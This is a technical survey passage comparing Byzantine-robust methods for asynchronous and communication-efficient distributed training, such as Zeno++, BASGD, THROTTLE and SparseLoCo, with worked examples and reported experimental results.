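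| Byzantine workers | Maximum delay | Honest gradients rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 5 | 47.4% |
| 0 of 10 | 10 | 49.4% |
| 4 of 10 | 5 | 47.9% |
| 4 of 10 | 15 | 56.7% |
| 8 of 10 | 5 | 52.7% |
| 8 of 10 | 15 | 60.5% |

When nobody attacked, Zeno++ learned only slightly more slowly than plain asynchronous training, even though the server discarded about half of the honest work. With four attackers, it was still only slightly slower than plain training without an attack. With eight, it learned more slowly but made reasonable progress, while plain asynchronous training and Kardam both failed. Honest workers sent only a fifth of the messages in the eight-attacker test, so the honest gradients that Zeno++ applied made up 8% to 9% of all messages.

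The rejection rates also show how noisy the comparison is. The threshold in these runs never exceeds 0.02, because the tolerance can only lower it. About half of the honest gradients were therefore at an angle of 89° or more to the server's gradient. The same thing happened without attackers, so the likely causes are delay and sampling noise. If two gradients come from separate samples at the same model, their cosine is roughly the squared length of the true gradient divided by the sum of that squared length and the noise variance. A cosine of 0.02 then corresponds to a noise variance about 49 times the squared length of the true gradient. Larger samples would let the server raise the threshold without losing more honest gradients, but they would require more computation.

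These runs probably didn't reach the stage at which the test becomes lenient. When the threshold is below zero, any gradient that fails the test would pass if reversed. The attackers sent reversed honest gradients, so if the threshold had usually been negative, a test that rejected half of the honest gradients would have accepted about half of the false ones. Xie and colleagues report that Zeno++ filtered out most of the false gradients, which suggests the threshold was usually positive and ‖v‖² was above 5. They also found that the results were generally insensitive to ε, as expected if v was long. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how Zeno++ handles an attacker who waits until v is short.

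The paper's appendix adds a label-flipping attack. The natural way to exploit the test would be to use knowledge of v to stay just inside the accepted angle, but neither attack does this.

Xie and colleagues also trained a language model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over two million words, with zero, four or six attackers among ten workers. Zeno++ rejected only about 10% of the honest gradients. Without attackers, it learned as fast as plain asynchronous training, and with them it learned slightly more slowly. The settings were very different from those for CIFAR-10. With γ = 20, ρ = 10 and ε = 2, the threshold was 0.5 − 2/‖v‖², which is much stricter than the CIFAR-10 threshold when v is long, but every update passes once ‖v‖² falls below 1.33. The theorem doesn't cover these runs because it requires γ to be below 1.

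### Could the server train on the trusted data alone?

The 2,500 trusted images were enough to judge gradients but not to train a good model without the workers. Xie and colleagues trained on these images alone, with a step size tuned for the purpose, and the model did badly on both the training and the test images. Zeno++ did much better, even with eight attackers.

*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) makes the same comparison for a method that also relies on a trusted set but trains in rounds. The table gives the best test accuracy of an 18-layer image network when 60% of the workers were Byzantine and flipped their labels.

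| Trusted images | Training on the trusted images alone | Training with the workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 60.9% | 91.3% |
| 100 | At most 28.7% | 89.4% |

Doubling the training time on the trusted images didn't help. It changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, and accuracy ended below its best value, which suggests that the network was overfitting to the small sample. When the workers took part in training, the size of the trusted set had little effect.

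A small dataset is more useful for checking gradients than for training a model because checking requires much less information. Training has to determine millions of parameters, whereas checking an update only requires estimating whether the loss falls in one direction, which a worker has already computed from other data. Zeno++ uses the trusted data only to set each update's length and to accept or reject it, so the model has little opportunity to memorize them.

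The objection is stronger when the trusted set is large, because the workers then contribute mostly computing power. That computing power may still be useful to an organization that trains on its own data in its own data centre. Such an organization can set aside a clean sample with very little effort, and it uses many machines to save time.

### When the trusted data are unrepresentative

Zeno++ accepts updates that lower the trusted loss, so the trusted data determine which updates it accepts. Suppose the model is a single number x, the honest workers' average loss is ½(x − 1)² and the trusted loss is ½(x − 0.8)². With ε = 0, the server accepts exactly those gradients that have the same sign as v = x − 0.8.

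If training starts at x = 0, the honest gradients pass until the model approaches 0.8. The steps shrink to zero there because the server rescales them to the length of v, so the model never reaches the honest optimum at 1. If training starts at x = 2, the model moves down and stops just below 1, where the server begins to reject honest gradients. An attacker can then pull the model down to 0.8 by sending any positive number, and the honest workers can't move it back up.

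With a tolerance of 0.1 and the other CIFAR-10 settings, the server accepts every update while x is between about 0.49 and 1.11. Honest workers can then reach the optimum at 1, but attackers can push the model anywhere in that range. The tolerance allows both honest disagreement and attacks, as the spread among honest updates does for a robust aggregator.

A moderate mismatch between the trusted data and the workers' data may only slow training. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* reports that trusted images with a different appearance from the workers' images delayed convergence but didn't prevent it. Missing content is probably a more serious problem. If the trusted set contains no examples of a rare class, the test can't measure how useful a worker with such examples is. It also can't detect targeted poisoning that affects only inputs unlike any in the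 trusted set.

### AFLGuard and later methods

*AFLGuard* tests the distance between two updates instead of the angle. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, have the server accept a worker's update g if

‖g − v‖ ≤ λ‖v‖,

where v is again the server's own update on trusted data and λ is a setting. The server doesn't rescale g, because this condition limits its length as well as its direction. With λ = 0.5, an accepted update is at most 30° from v and between half and one and a half times as long.

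Noise makes AFLGuard's λ difficult to choose. Two perpendicular vectors of the same length are 1.41 times that length apart. If honest gradients are as noisy as in the CIFAR-10 tests of Zeno++, λ has to be about 1.4 to admit even half of those as long as v. But the server then also accepts −0.4v, which points in the opposite direction to v. Zeno++ would reject that update unless v was very short, so its angle test copes better with this kind of noise. This comparison assumes that both methods use the same small samples. AFLGuard's distance test becomes more useful when updates are less noisy.

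Fang and colleagues report that AFLGuard withstands both untargeted and targeted attacks, including adaptive ones designed against it, and that it does better than earlier asynchronous defences. Adaptive attacks are a harder test than the fixed ones that Xie and colleagues used.

Later methods also use trusted data to weight updates instead of only accepting or rejecting them. *Bant* (2025) describes two ways to set the weights in each iteration. One weights each worker's gradient according to how much it lowers the loss on the server's data, and the other solves a small optimization problem to find the weights that lower this loss the most. *Bant* proves convergence for convex and nonconvex losses even if only one worker is reliably honest, and tests the methods on CIFAR-10 and heart recordings. Weighting works best when the server can compare several gradients at once, which a fully asynchronous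 server can't do.

All these methods depend on the source of their trusted data. Xie and colleagues suggest an ordinary validation set, a trusted third party, or a group of trusted workers who upload some of their data with noise added for privacy. Cox and colleagues object to keeping a dataset on the server because of privacy. In *SecureAFL*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), including AFLGuard's first author, Minghong Fang, say it is often unrealistic to assume that the server has data closely matching the workers'. Their method instead compares each update with the same worker's previous one.

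## Buffers, stored gradients and down-weighting of fast workers

Without trusted data, a server that receives gradients one at a time has to build a group of them to compare. It can hold arrivals back until it has enough, reuse the last message from each worker, or apply each gradient as it arrives while giving repeated reports from the same worker less and less weight.

### BASGD fills its buffers before it moves

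*BASGD* holds arrivals back. Yi-Rui Yang and Wu-Jun Li introduced it in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*; SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual name for training on gradients from random samples. The server keeps B buffers and works as follows:

1. A gradient arrives from worker number s. The server puts it in buffer s mod B, the remainder when s is divided by B, so each worker always fills the same buffer.
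2. Each buffer stores the average of the gradients it has received since the last model update.
3. The server immediately sends the current model back, so no worker ever waits for another.
4. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server runs a robust aggregator on the B averages, moves the model and empties the buffers.

A Byzantine worker can corrupt only the buffer it is assigned to, however often it sends updates. Since b attackers corrupt at most b buffers, a median or trimmed mean needs B ≥ 2b + 1 buffers. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, it needs at least 11.

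At least b + 1 buffers then belong entirely to honest workers, and the server can't update the model until all of these have received a gradient. Flooding therefore gives the attackers no extra votes and can't make the model advance faster than honest workers send gradients. Otsuka and colleagues' objection to assuming a known maximum delay has little force here, because delay is counted in model updates and flooding five buffers produces no updates.

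Workers that stop replying are a greater threat, because if all the workers of one buffer do so, the buffer stays empty and training stops. Yang and Li therefore add a timer. When no update has happened for a set time, the server empties all the buffers and spreads the workers that have recently replied evenly over them. This needs at least B responding workers. If all b attackers are silent, the server needs n − b ≥ 2b + 1, or n ≥ 3b + 1, which is also the limit for Kardam and Catalyst. Honest workers that are too slow also reduce the number of attackers that the method can tolerate, since they are counted together with the attackers in the theorems.

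### The speed lost to waiting

The number of buffers determines speed and safety. The table is for 25 workers with equal average speeds and random reporting times. All are honest except in the last column, where 5 are attackers. That column gives the smallest κ any aggregator could achieve on the buffers.

| Buffers | Average number of gradients per model update | Attackers tolerated | Smallest κ with 5 attackers |
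|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No guarantee |
| 5 | 11 | 2 | No guarantee |
| 11 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| 25 | 95 | 12 | 0.33 |

With one buffer, BASGD is plain asynchronous training. With 25, every worker has its own buffer and the server has to wait for the slowest worker. Averaging the extra gradients reduces the noise. With 11 buffers, each holds about three gradients on average, which cuts the noise variance to roughly a third. That reduction doesn't make up for a κ 15 times as high as with 25 buffers.

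Faster workers do not always shorten the wait for the next model update, because a fast worker adds gradients only to its own buffer, and the update happens only once the emptiest buffer has enough.

### What the theorems for BASGD guarantee

Yang and Li prove several bounds for nonconvex losses, all of which assume that the true gradient has norm at most G. The first bound covers the median and trimmed mean, and its error floor contains a term of order dGσ, where d is the number of model parameters. The assumption already limits the squared gradient norm to G², so the bound is informative only if σ is below about G/d. For a model with a million parameters, that would require almost noiseless gradients.

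The second bound carries over results from synchronous training. Suppose that, without any delay, the aggregator's output would on average be within a distance e of the true gradient. BASGD then reaches a squared gradient norm of at most about eG, plus terms that shrink with training. If e is a tenth of G, the part that doesn't shrink is 0.1G². This is well below the assumed limit of G², but it still allows a gradient about a third as long as the assumed maximum.

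The third bound is for *BASGDm*, in which workers send momentum instead of fresh gradients. If all workers draw from the same data and the momentum weight rises toward 1 with the length of training, the floor disappears. The squared gradient norm falls like T^(−1/2), as it does for momentum in synchronous training. The number of updates needed is proportional to

(4κ + 1) × (σ² + 8(4κ + 1)(τₘₐₓ + 1)²G²),

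where τₘₐₓ is the longest delay of a worker that the theorem doesn't count as faulty. With τₘₐₓ = 9, the delay part is at least 800G², so it outweighs the noise unless σ is more than 28 times G. Without attackers, delay affects only a term that shrinks like 1/T in plain asynchronous training. Yang and Li consider some loss reasonable, because delay gives attackers more room, but they don't know whether this much is necessary. For workers with different data, they leave the removal of the floor as an open problem.

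### Tests of BASGD with 30 workers

Yang and Li compared BASGD and BASGDm with Kardam on CIFAR-10, using ten buffers against 3 attackers and fifteen against 6. BASGDm did much better than the other two methods under the Empire attack with either number of attackers, and under the ALIE attack with 6. With 3 attackers, ALIE was too weak to separate the methods.

Without attacks, BASGD lost a little accuracy compared with plain asynchronous training, and it lost more as the number of buffers rose. Going through the data 160 times took 1,172 seconds with plain training, 1,191 with BASGDm and the trimmed mean, and 1,289 with BASGDm and centered clipping. Buffers therefore added little time for the same number of gradients, but BASGDm made at most one model update for every ten gradients.

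Another test varied the timer setting, with 3 attackers and 3 honest workers that took ten times as long as the rest. Any setting from 0.1 to 10 seconds worked well and beat synchronous training with momentum. At 0.01 seconds the server emptied the buffers so often that the model hardly moved, and at 100 seconds the slow buffers delayed training.

Momentum mattered more on text. With 3 attackers among 30 workers training a language model on WikiText-2, BASGD with the trimmed mean did slightly worse than Kardam under the Empire and ALIE attacks. BASGDm, which adds momentum, beat Kardam with all three aggregators tested.

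### Weighing each worker's latest message

The server can store the last message from every worker. Whenever a new one arrives, it aggregates all n stored messages and updates the model without waiting for more gradients. Dahan and Levy weight each message by the number of updates its worker has supplied so far, because an honest worker that has sent a hundred updates has averaged more data than one that has sent ten, so its message contains less noise.

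Their definition of a *weighted robust aggregator* extends the one for κ. Suppose the messages x₁, …, xₙ have weights s₁, …, sₙ and the honest workers hold at least a share 1 − λ of the total weight, where λ < ½. The squared distance between the output and the weighted average of the honest messages must be at most κ times their weighted spread. If all weights are equal, λ is the Byzantine share of workers.

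Suppose three honest workers report 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 after 10, 30 and 20 updates, and an attacker reports 5.0 after 40. Weighted by update count, the honest average is 1.05. The weighted median is the first value, in increasing order, at which the running total of weights passes half the total. The total is 100 and the running totals are 10, 40, 60 and 100, so the weighted median is 1.2. If the attacker sends 30 more updates, the total becomes 130 and the weighted median rises to 5.0. The ordinary median does not depend on the update counts, so it is 1.1 in both cases.

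The full method, asynchronous robust μ²-SGD, has four steps:

1. A worker's message arrives. The server replaces that worker's old message and adds 1 to its count.
2. The server runs the weighted aggregator on the n stored messages and moves the model.
3. It sends the worker a running average of all models so far, in which later models weigh more.
4. The worker draws a new data sample and updates its running average of gradients with the momentum form of variance reduction.

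The third step limits the harm from delay. After 1,000 updates, one more update moves the average model by at most about 0.2% of the width of the region of allowed models. A message delayed by 24 updates therefore comes from a model at most about 5% of that width away from the current average, and this distance shrinks as training continues.

### The rate without an error floor

For convex losses and workers that draw from the same data, Dahan and Levy prove that the expected gap to the lowest loss is at most of order

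(G*D + LD²μ√(1 + κ))/T + Dσ̃√(1 + κn)/√T.

Here D is the width of the region of allowed models, G* is the length of the gradient at the best model in that region, and μ is the longest delay in progress, averaged over training. The quantity σ̃² combines the sampling noise with a term for irregular delays. The bound goes to zero as T grows. Dahan and Levy state that the bounds for earlier asynchronous methods all had a nonzero floor and depended on d.

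Attackers mainly multiply the number of updates needed by 1 + κn. With 25 workers and a fifth of the updates false, this factor is 9.3 for the best possible κ, 0.33, and 45 for the weighted median, whose κ is 1.8 by Dahan and Levy's formula. Even without attackers, the median's κ is 1, so the factor is 26.

To avoid that drawback, Dahan and Levy start from the median, keep the nearest messages that together hold a share 1 − λ of the weight, and average them. The resulting κ falls to zero as λ does. Its proven bound is 60λ(1 + κ₀), where κ₀ is the κ of the starting rule, so the bound improves on κ₀ only if attackers send fewer than one update in 60. In the experiments, this extra step sometimes improved accuracy even when attackers sent a much larger share of the updates.

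The rate relies on the assumption that attackers always send fewer than half of the updates. Because the counts serve as weights, attackers who break this assumption by sending a flood of updates also get most of the weight.

Counting every worker once would keep the honest majority, but each false message would still trigger a step that uses old stored honest gradients. For example, with the loss ½x², the model at 1, a step size of 0.1 and all stored honest gradients equal to 1, ten false messages move the model to the minimum at 0. Ten more move it to −1, although the median returns an honest gradient every time. Running averages slow this drift but don't rule it out. BASGD avoids the problem because its steps need fresh honest gradients.

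The method also needs a stored vector per worker on the server and two gradients per update from the worker. Dahan and Levy compared weighted and unweighted aggregators on CIFAR-10 with 17 workers, 8 of them Byzantine. They set the Byzantine workers' share of the updates to 0.3 and 0.4, and weighting gave higher accuracy throughout. The setup favoured weighting, because the Byzantine workers made up 47% of the workers but sent a smaller share of the updates, so the weights reduced their influence. Their real shares were probably lower than the settings, since Otsuka and colleagues, who reused the code, report that it rounds 0.4 to one false update in three.

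### Stored momentum for absent clients

Storing messages also helps when training runs in rounds but only a few workers take part in each. A random sample can contain mostly attackers, so FedRo needs a minimum sample size. With 150 workers, 30 of them Byzantine, and 15 sampled per round, there is about a 71% chance that attackers are the majority in at least one of 500 rounds.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) avoid this in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* by having the server combine fresh momentum from the sampled workers with stored momentum from all the others. The aggregator then receives 150 vectors, of which 30 are false, even if the whole sample is Byzantine. They prove that their method, DeMoA, is Byzantine-robust under partial participation. In their experiments with 20% Byzantine workers and 10% participation, DeMoA reached the best accuracy, while existing methods failed.

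When the server stores and reuses each worker's last momentum, some of it is out of date. At 10% participation, a worker reports every ten rounds on average, but at any time about 12% of workers have been absent for 20 rounds or more. Their stored momentum was computed on older models, which increases the spread among honest workers' messages. The server also needs memory for every worker that might take part, so this approach suits a few hundred organizations better than millions of phones.

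*Clipping gradient differences* needs no such archive. Malinovsky and others proposed it in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) as an extension of Byz-VR-MARINA, in which workers send the change in their gradient since the last model. If the loss is L-smooth, an honest worker's gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moved, so the server can shorten any longer message to about that length without distorting honest ones. If the model moves by 0.1/L times the length of the current gradient estimate, the sampled workers can shift the estimate by only about a tenth of its length, even if they are all attackers.

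The method can then tolerate a few bad rounds but not a long series of them, so it still needs occasional rounds with all workers. In his thesis, Malinovskii lists more realistic Byzantine robustness as a direction for future work.

### THROTTLE: each repeat counts for less

THROTTLE, which Otsuka and colleagues published in September 2026, applies every gradient on arrival, as plain asynchronous training does, but limits how far any worker can move the model in one round. It uses a number q > 1 and proceeds as follows:

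1. The server sends the same model to all n workers.
2. When a worker reports for the first time in the round, the server clips the report around a guess, as in centered clipping, and applies it with weight 1/n. The guess comes from the first reports of the previous round.
3. If the worker reports again, the server clips the gradient to a maximum length and applies it with weight 1/q. The next report gets 1/q², then 1/q³, and so on. After each report, the worker receives the new model and continues.
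4. Once every worker has reported at least once, the round ends. The server sends the current model to everyone, the workers abandon the gradients they are computing, and all the weights start again.

Because of the restart, all first reports come from the same model, so the server can compare them. It still has to process them one at a time, which rules out a median. Otsuka and colleagues prove that the server needs the guess. Suppose it applied a fixed rule f to each report, without a guess, and averaged the results. If all workers send the same value a, the output must be a, so f has to leave every value unchanged. The output is then the plain average, which a single attacker can control.

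The total weight of one worker in a round can't exceed

1/n + 1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³ + … = 1/n + 1/(q − 1),

because the powers of 1/q form a geometric series. A worker that sends a million updates stays below this cap. The table gives it for 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine.

| q | Cap for one worker | Cap for 5 attackers together | Error term, in units of G² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.04 | 50.2 | 2,500 |
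| 1.5 | 2.04 | 10.2 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 51 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The first reports of the 20 honest workers have a total weight of 0.8. If the honest workers send only these while the attackers flood the server with reports, the attackers hold less than half the total weight only when q is above 9.3. With q = 1.1, the attackers can have more than 60 times the honest workers' weight, because a second report counts for 0.91 and a first report for only 0.04.

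### The error term and the useful range of q

For nonconvex losses and workers that share the same data, the theorem on THROTTLE has an error floor of order

θ × (κσ² + G²b²/(q − 1)²),

where G now bounds the length of every honest gradient, including its noise. The factor θ is the share of the total weight in training that belongs to first reports. The κσ² part is the usual floor of robust training without memory. The other part comes from attackers' repeated reports, and remains even when gradients have no noise, so momentum can't remove it. In return, the theorem needs no limit on the attackers' share of the updates.

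The last column of the table shows this second part before multiplying by θ. By assumption, no squared gradient norm exceeds G², so a floor above 1 in that column gives no information. Multiplying by θ lowers the floor, but not enough for small q. θ is lowest when all 25 workers keep reporting indefinitely, and even then the error term is about 10G² at q = 1.1 and 2G² at q = 1.5. The proof also multiplies this term by 34, so even in this most favourable case q must be above 20 before the bound improves on the assumed G².

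Large values of q remove most of the benefit of asynchrony. At q = 20, a worker's third report has a weight of 0.0025, so reports after the second hardly matter. All repeated reports together can add at most 1.3 times the weight of the first reports, compared with 250 times at q = 1.1.

Otsuka and colleagues measured speed only at small q. They ran 40 workers without attackers on a least-squares problem with 400 parameters, and gave each method 32,000 gradients and its own tuned step size. The table gives the average gap to the lowest loss near the end of training, over three runs.

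| Method | Gap to the lowest loss, in millionths |
|---|---|
| THROTTLE, q = 1.5 | 2.6 |
| THROTTLE, q = 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Plain asynchronous training | 137 |
| Synchronous training | 3,460 |
| BASGDm, without robust aggregation | 6,990 |
| BASGD, without robust aggregation | 8,890 |
| μ²-SGD, without robust aggregation | 18,200 |

Otsuka and colleagues call q = 1.1 the best setting, which may be true of the single run they plot. Averaged over three runs, q = 1.5 did better, but the results for q = 1.1 varied by more than their mean, so it is unclear which setting is better. Both did much better than plain asynchronous training, which the researchers attribute to the larger step size that throttling permits. Nobody has yet shown a speed gain at a value of q for which the theorem gives a useful guarantee against 5 attackers.

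### A worker that never replies

A round of THROTTLE ends only when every worker has reported, and the algorithm has no time limit. One Byzantine worker that sends nothing, or an honest worker that crashes, keeps the first round open forever. The other workers keep reporting, but the weight of their reports shrinks with each repeat, and the model eventually stops changing. With q = 1.1, a worker's report after a hundred repeats has a weight of 0.00007.

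The theorem doesn't contradict this, because its error bound shrinks as the total weight of the updates grows, not as their number grows. In one endless round with 25 workers, that total can never exceed 251 at q = 1.1 or 1.5 at q = 51.

Otsuka and colleagues tested a slow worker, which slept for 100 times its computing time after every gradient. This had little effect on convergence per gradient. However, the worker still sent 1.7% of the gradients, when an equal share among 40 workers would be 2.5%, so it was only about one and a half times as slow as the others. This is probably because computing a gradient took a small part of each cycle.

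A timer like BASGD's would be a natural fix. If the server closed a round after n − b workers had reported, silent attackers couldn't block the round, but n would have to exceed 3b, as it must whenever a server proceeds without the last b replies. The proof would also need to cover rounds with missing workers, and honest workers that were always slow would lose their influence.

### THROTTLE under flooding and the Empire attack

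In a set of MNIST experiments, Otsuka and colleagues compared THROTTLE, with q = 1.1 and 1.5, against Kardam, BASGD, BASGDm and μ²-SGD. The main text gives 25 workers but the appendix lists 20, both with 5 attackers. Each run ended after 16,000 honest updates, a little over four passes through the data. The researchers chose step sizes without attackers, and at the best setting Kardam reached 70.3% accuracy, while the other methods reached between 98.7% and 99.2%.

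Under flooding, THROTTLE kept high accuracy at all four rates tested, even when the attackers sent 94% of all updates. It beat BASGDm when the attackers repeated a fixed vector and beat μ²-SGD with the geometric median under both flooding and ALIE.

μ²-SGD's failure is unsurprising, because flooding breaks its assumption at shares of one half or more. BASGDm should resist flooding in principle. It had eleven buffers, the fewest that can withstand five attackers, and a trimmed mean that discarded the five highest and five lowest values in each coordinate. If the attackers spoil five buffers and push them all the same way, the one value left is the highest or lowest of the six honest ones. Every update then has an error as large as the spread of the honest values allows. More buffers would have reduced this error but slowed training.

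Random vectors are also a mild form of flooding, since they have no particular direction relative to the gradient. The Empire attack, which sends −6 times the average of the latest honest gradients, harmed THROTTLE much more even though the attackers sent only a third of the updates.

| Method | Accuracy under Empire |
|---|---|
| BASGDm | 96.0% |
| μ²-SGD with the geometric median | 94.0% |
| THROTTLE, the two values of q | 59.6% and 61.5% |

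Clipping is a likely reason. The experiments shortened repeated gradients to length 1, which was usually less than their full length, whereas the theorem assumes that clipping never changes an honest gradient. After clipping, honest and false gradients differ only in direction. A gradient from 16 images is noisy, so its cosine with the true gradient might be 0.4. The attackers send the reverse of an average over many honest gradients, which is much less noisy, so its cosine might be −0.9. With two honest updates for every false one, the honest updates add 0.8 in the right direction and the false one subtracts 0.9, so the model moves backward.

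Momentum reduces the noise in each honest worker's message before clipping, and both methods that resisted Empire use it. Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding momentum to THROTTLE and tuning the clipping length would narrow the gap. They also warn that momentum works poorly with stale gradients, because its running average retains errors caused by delay along with useful history.

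## Local steps, compression and delay together

A training system can combine all three ways of saving time by letting workers take many local steps, compress their updates and send them late. Local steps and delay change how much the honest workers' updates differ, and compression then magnifies that difference.

### An estimate of the combined spread

Suppose the sampling noise is σ² = 1 and the heterogeneity is ζ² = 0.1. Fresh, uncompressed gradients from a single step then have a spread of 1.1. Ten local steps reduce it to σ²/K + ζ² = 0.2. Let delay add a squared error of 0.1, which is roughly what ten updates of length 0.03 cause when L = 1. The spread is now 0.3. If each worker finally sends its own random tenth of the entries, ω is 9, and the formula for independent random compression gives

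(1 + 9) × 0.3 + 9‖ḡ‖² = 3 + 9‖ḡ‖².

Here ḡ is the average honest update, rescaled to the length of a single gradient.

| Measures in use | Honest spread |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 |
| Ten local steps | 0.2 |
| Ten local steps and delay | 0.3 |
| Compression | 11 + 9‖ḡ‖² |
| Ten local steps and compression | 2 + 9‖ḡ‖² |
| All three | 3 + 9‖ḡ‖² |

Delay adds to the spread, which compression then multiplies, so a delay error of 0.1 becomes 1.0 after compression. Local steps remain useful because they remove noise before compression can magnify it.

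These figures are only estimates, because they leave out the constants in the proofs and assume independent errors. If late workers' errors line up with the differences in their data, the 0.3 can grow to 0.5, which compression raises to 5. Local steps can also increase the delay error. With the same local step size, ten steps make each server update up to ten times as long, so the squared error from the same delay can be 100 times as large.

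Delay can also raise κ. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, the smallest possible κ is 0.33, but it rises to 0.5 if the server waits for only 20 replies. The limit on the attackers' squared push, κ times the spread, rises from 0.37 without local steps, compression or delay to 1.5 + 4.5‖ḡ‖² with all three. Since 4.5‖ḡ‖² alone exceeds the squared length of the average update, ‖ḡ‖², the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall.

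Some methods avoid the multiplication. RoSDHB's shared mask removes the 9‖ḡ‖² term, and its momentum removes most of the factor of ten. But a shared mask works only if the workers reply to the same request. Asynchronous workers fetch the model at different times and would receive different masks, unless the server kept using each mask for a while.

The EF21 methods compress only the change since a worker's last report, so their error depends on how far the model moves between reports. When workers kept one entry in ten and the step size was 0.01/L, the bound on the squared error was 4% of the squared length of the server's aggregate. If a worker reports only once every ten updates, the model can move ten times as far between reports, and the bound rises to 400%. Making the step size ten times smaller brings the bound back to 4%, so combining the measures then slows training instead of raising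 the error floor.

Theorems without compression differ on how delay and attacks combine. In the bound for BASGDm, κ multiplies the delay term. In Otsuka and colleagues' theorem for THROTTLE, a delay term of (n − 1)²G² is added to the attackers' terms. This sum is in a part of the bound that shrinks with training, so delay doesn't raise the error floor.

### Which combinations have a proof

FedRo, DeMoA and the clipping extension of Byz-VR-MARINA each combine one of the three measures (local steps, compression or late updates) with sampling a few workers per round. *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents FAR-SIGN, which combines very small messages with late updates. All four methods have guarantees against Byzantine workers.

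| Method | What it combines | Main condition | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRo | Local steps, sampled workers | No sample contains more attackers than the aggregator tolerates | Compression, late updates |
| Byz-VR-MARINA with clipping | Compression, sampled workers | All workers take part in some rounds | Local steps, late updates |
| DeMoA | Old stored messages, sampled workers | The server chooses who reports and stores a vector for every worker | Compression, local steps |
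| FAR-SIGN | One-number messages, late updates | All workers are equally likely to report next | Local steps |

Compression makes clipping less effective. Random-k multiplies the entries it keeps by d/k, so a message that keeps one entry in ten can be up to ten times as long as the original change. To avoid ever clipping an honest message, the server must set its clipping threshold ten times higher, which also lets attackers send changes ten times as long. Malinovskii separately analyzes bounded compressors, whose output length can't exceed a fixed multiple of the input length.

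In DeMoA, by Otsuka and colleagues, the server shrinks every stored vector slightly in each round, whether or not its worker takes part. If only the sampled workers' vectors shrank, the random choice of workers would add noise proportional to the length of the stored vectors.

Partial participation and attackers both lower DeMoA's limit on the step size, and their effects multiply. With 120 honest workers, κ = 0.2 and a fixed bound on heterogeneity, the largest step is about 1/(9.5L) when all workers take part. If a tenth take part in each round, it falls to 1/(95L) without attackers and to about 1/(1,040L) with them.

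### One number per message

Paul and colleagues didn't present FAR-SIGN as a compression method, but its workers upload only one number at a time. It works as follows:

1. Each worker has a fixed list of m directions in which the model can move. The server knows the list and keeps a running average for each direction.
2. The worker measures how fast the loss changes along one of its directions, at the model it last received, and sends the result.
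3. The server moves the model along that direction by a preset distance. The sign of the stored average determines which way.
4. The server updates the average with the new number and sends the worker the new model.

An attacker can give its own averages the wrong sign, but sending a huge number doesn't move the model any further. Taking the sign of an average instead of the sign of a single noisy measurement also removes the assumption that noise is symmetric, which signSGD with majority vote needed.

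Paul and colleagues prove that the model converges to the set of stationary points with probability one. The proof assumes that all honest workers measure the same loss, that the delays have a finite mean square, and that every worker is equally likely to report next. The last assumption means the proof doesn't cover attackers who flood the server with updates. They suggest that a server can handle unequal reporting rates by dividing each step by the worker's probability of reporting, but the server would have to know that probability.

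The directions must also be chosen so that, whatever the true gradient is, any b workers' readings add up to less than the other workers' combined. An honest majority is enough if each worker covers all d coordinates. With fewer directions, a gradient can be perpendicular to everything that some workers measure, so their readings are zero. At least 2b + 1 workers must always have a nonzero reading, because otherwise b of them could match all the others.

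With 25 workers, 5 attackers and a million parameters, each worker needs at least 66,667 directions. The bound on convergence speed contains the factor m^(3/2) × n, which is then about 430 million. The bound shrinks slightly more slowly than T^(−1/4), so it guarantees nothing useful for a network of this size. The method also doesn't reduce traffic from the server to the workers, because the server returns the full model each time the workers send a number.

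In tests on MNIST with 24% Byzantine workers and nearly identical data, FAR-SIGN reached 80% accuracy in 11 to 37 seconds, while the fastest robust-aggregation method needed 223 to 420 seconds. FAR-SIGN's final accuracy was 89.6% without an attack and 89.0% when attackers sent constant values. That is low for MNIST, where a simple linear classifier reaches about 92%, so the test mainly shows fast early progress.

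### All three measures, with honest workers only

*Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) covers local steps, biased compression and delay together, but assumes that all workers are honest. It finds that compression under delay increases the variance of the updates, and that differences in the workers' data make this worse. This agrees with the estimate above, in which compression magnifies the other errors. Adding error feedback makes the method robust to the combination.

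That remedy may not work when some workers are attackers, because ordinary error feedback makes honest workers' messages differ from one another within a round. None of the works discussed here proves a guarantee for training that combines local steps, compression and delay with Byzantine workers.

### SparseLoCo: many local steps and sparse updates

Researchers who train language models over the internet combine local steps with compression, a pair missing from the table of proofs. Their starting point is DiLoCo, which Douillard and others proposed in 2023. Each worker takes many steps with AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models. The workers then average their changes and apply momentum to the result. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, replaced that momentum with error feedback on each worker. A round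 of their method, *SparseLoCo*, has four steps:

1. Each worker copies the shared model and takes K steps on its own data.
2. It adds the total change to 0.95 times its memory of what it left out before.
3. It divides the sum into chunks of 4,096 entries, keeps the largest few in each chunk and rounds them to 2 bits. The rest goes into the memory.
4. The workers exchange their compressed updates, take the plain average and move the model.

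The experiment used a model with 512 million parameters, trained on eight workers, with K = 15 for the two methods that use local steps. Lower loss is better.

| Method | Final loss | Size of one message | Messages per worker | Total per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, communicating at every step | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB |
| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries kept | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

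SparseLoCo nearly matched full communication with about 890 times less traffic. Random-k, the compressor used in many of the robustness theorems, did much worse at the same density, with a loss of 2.98.

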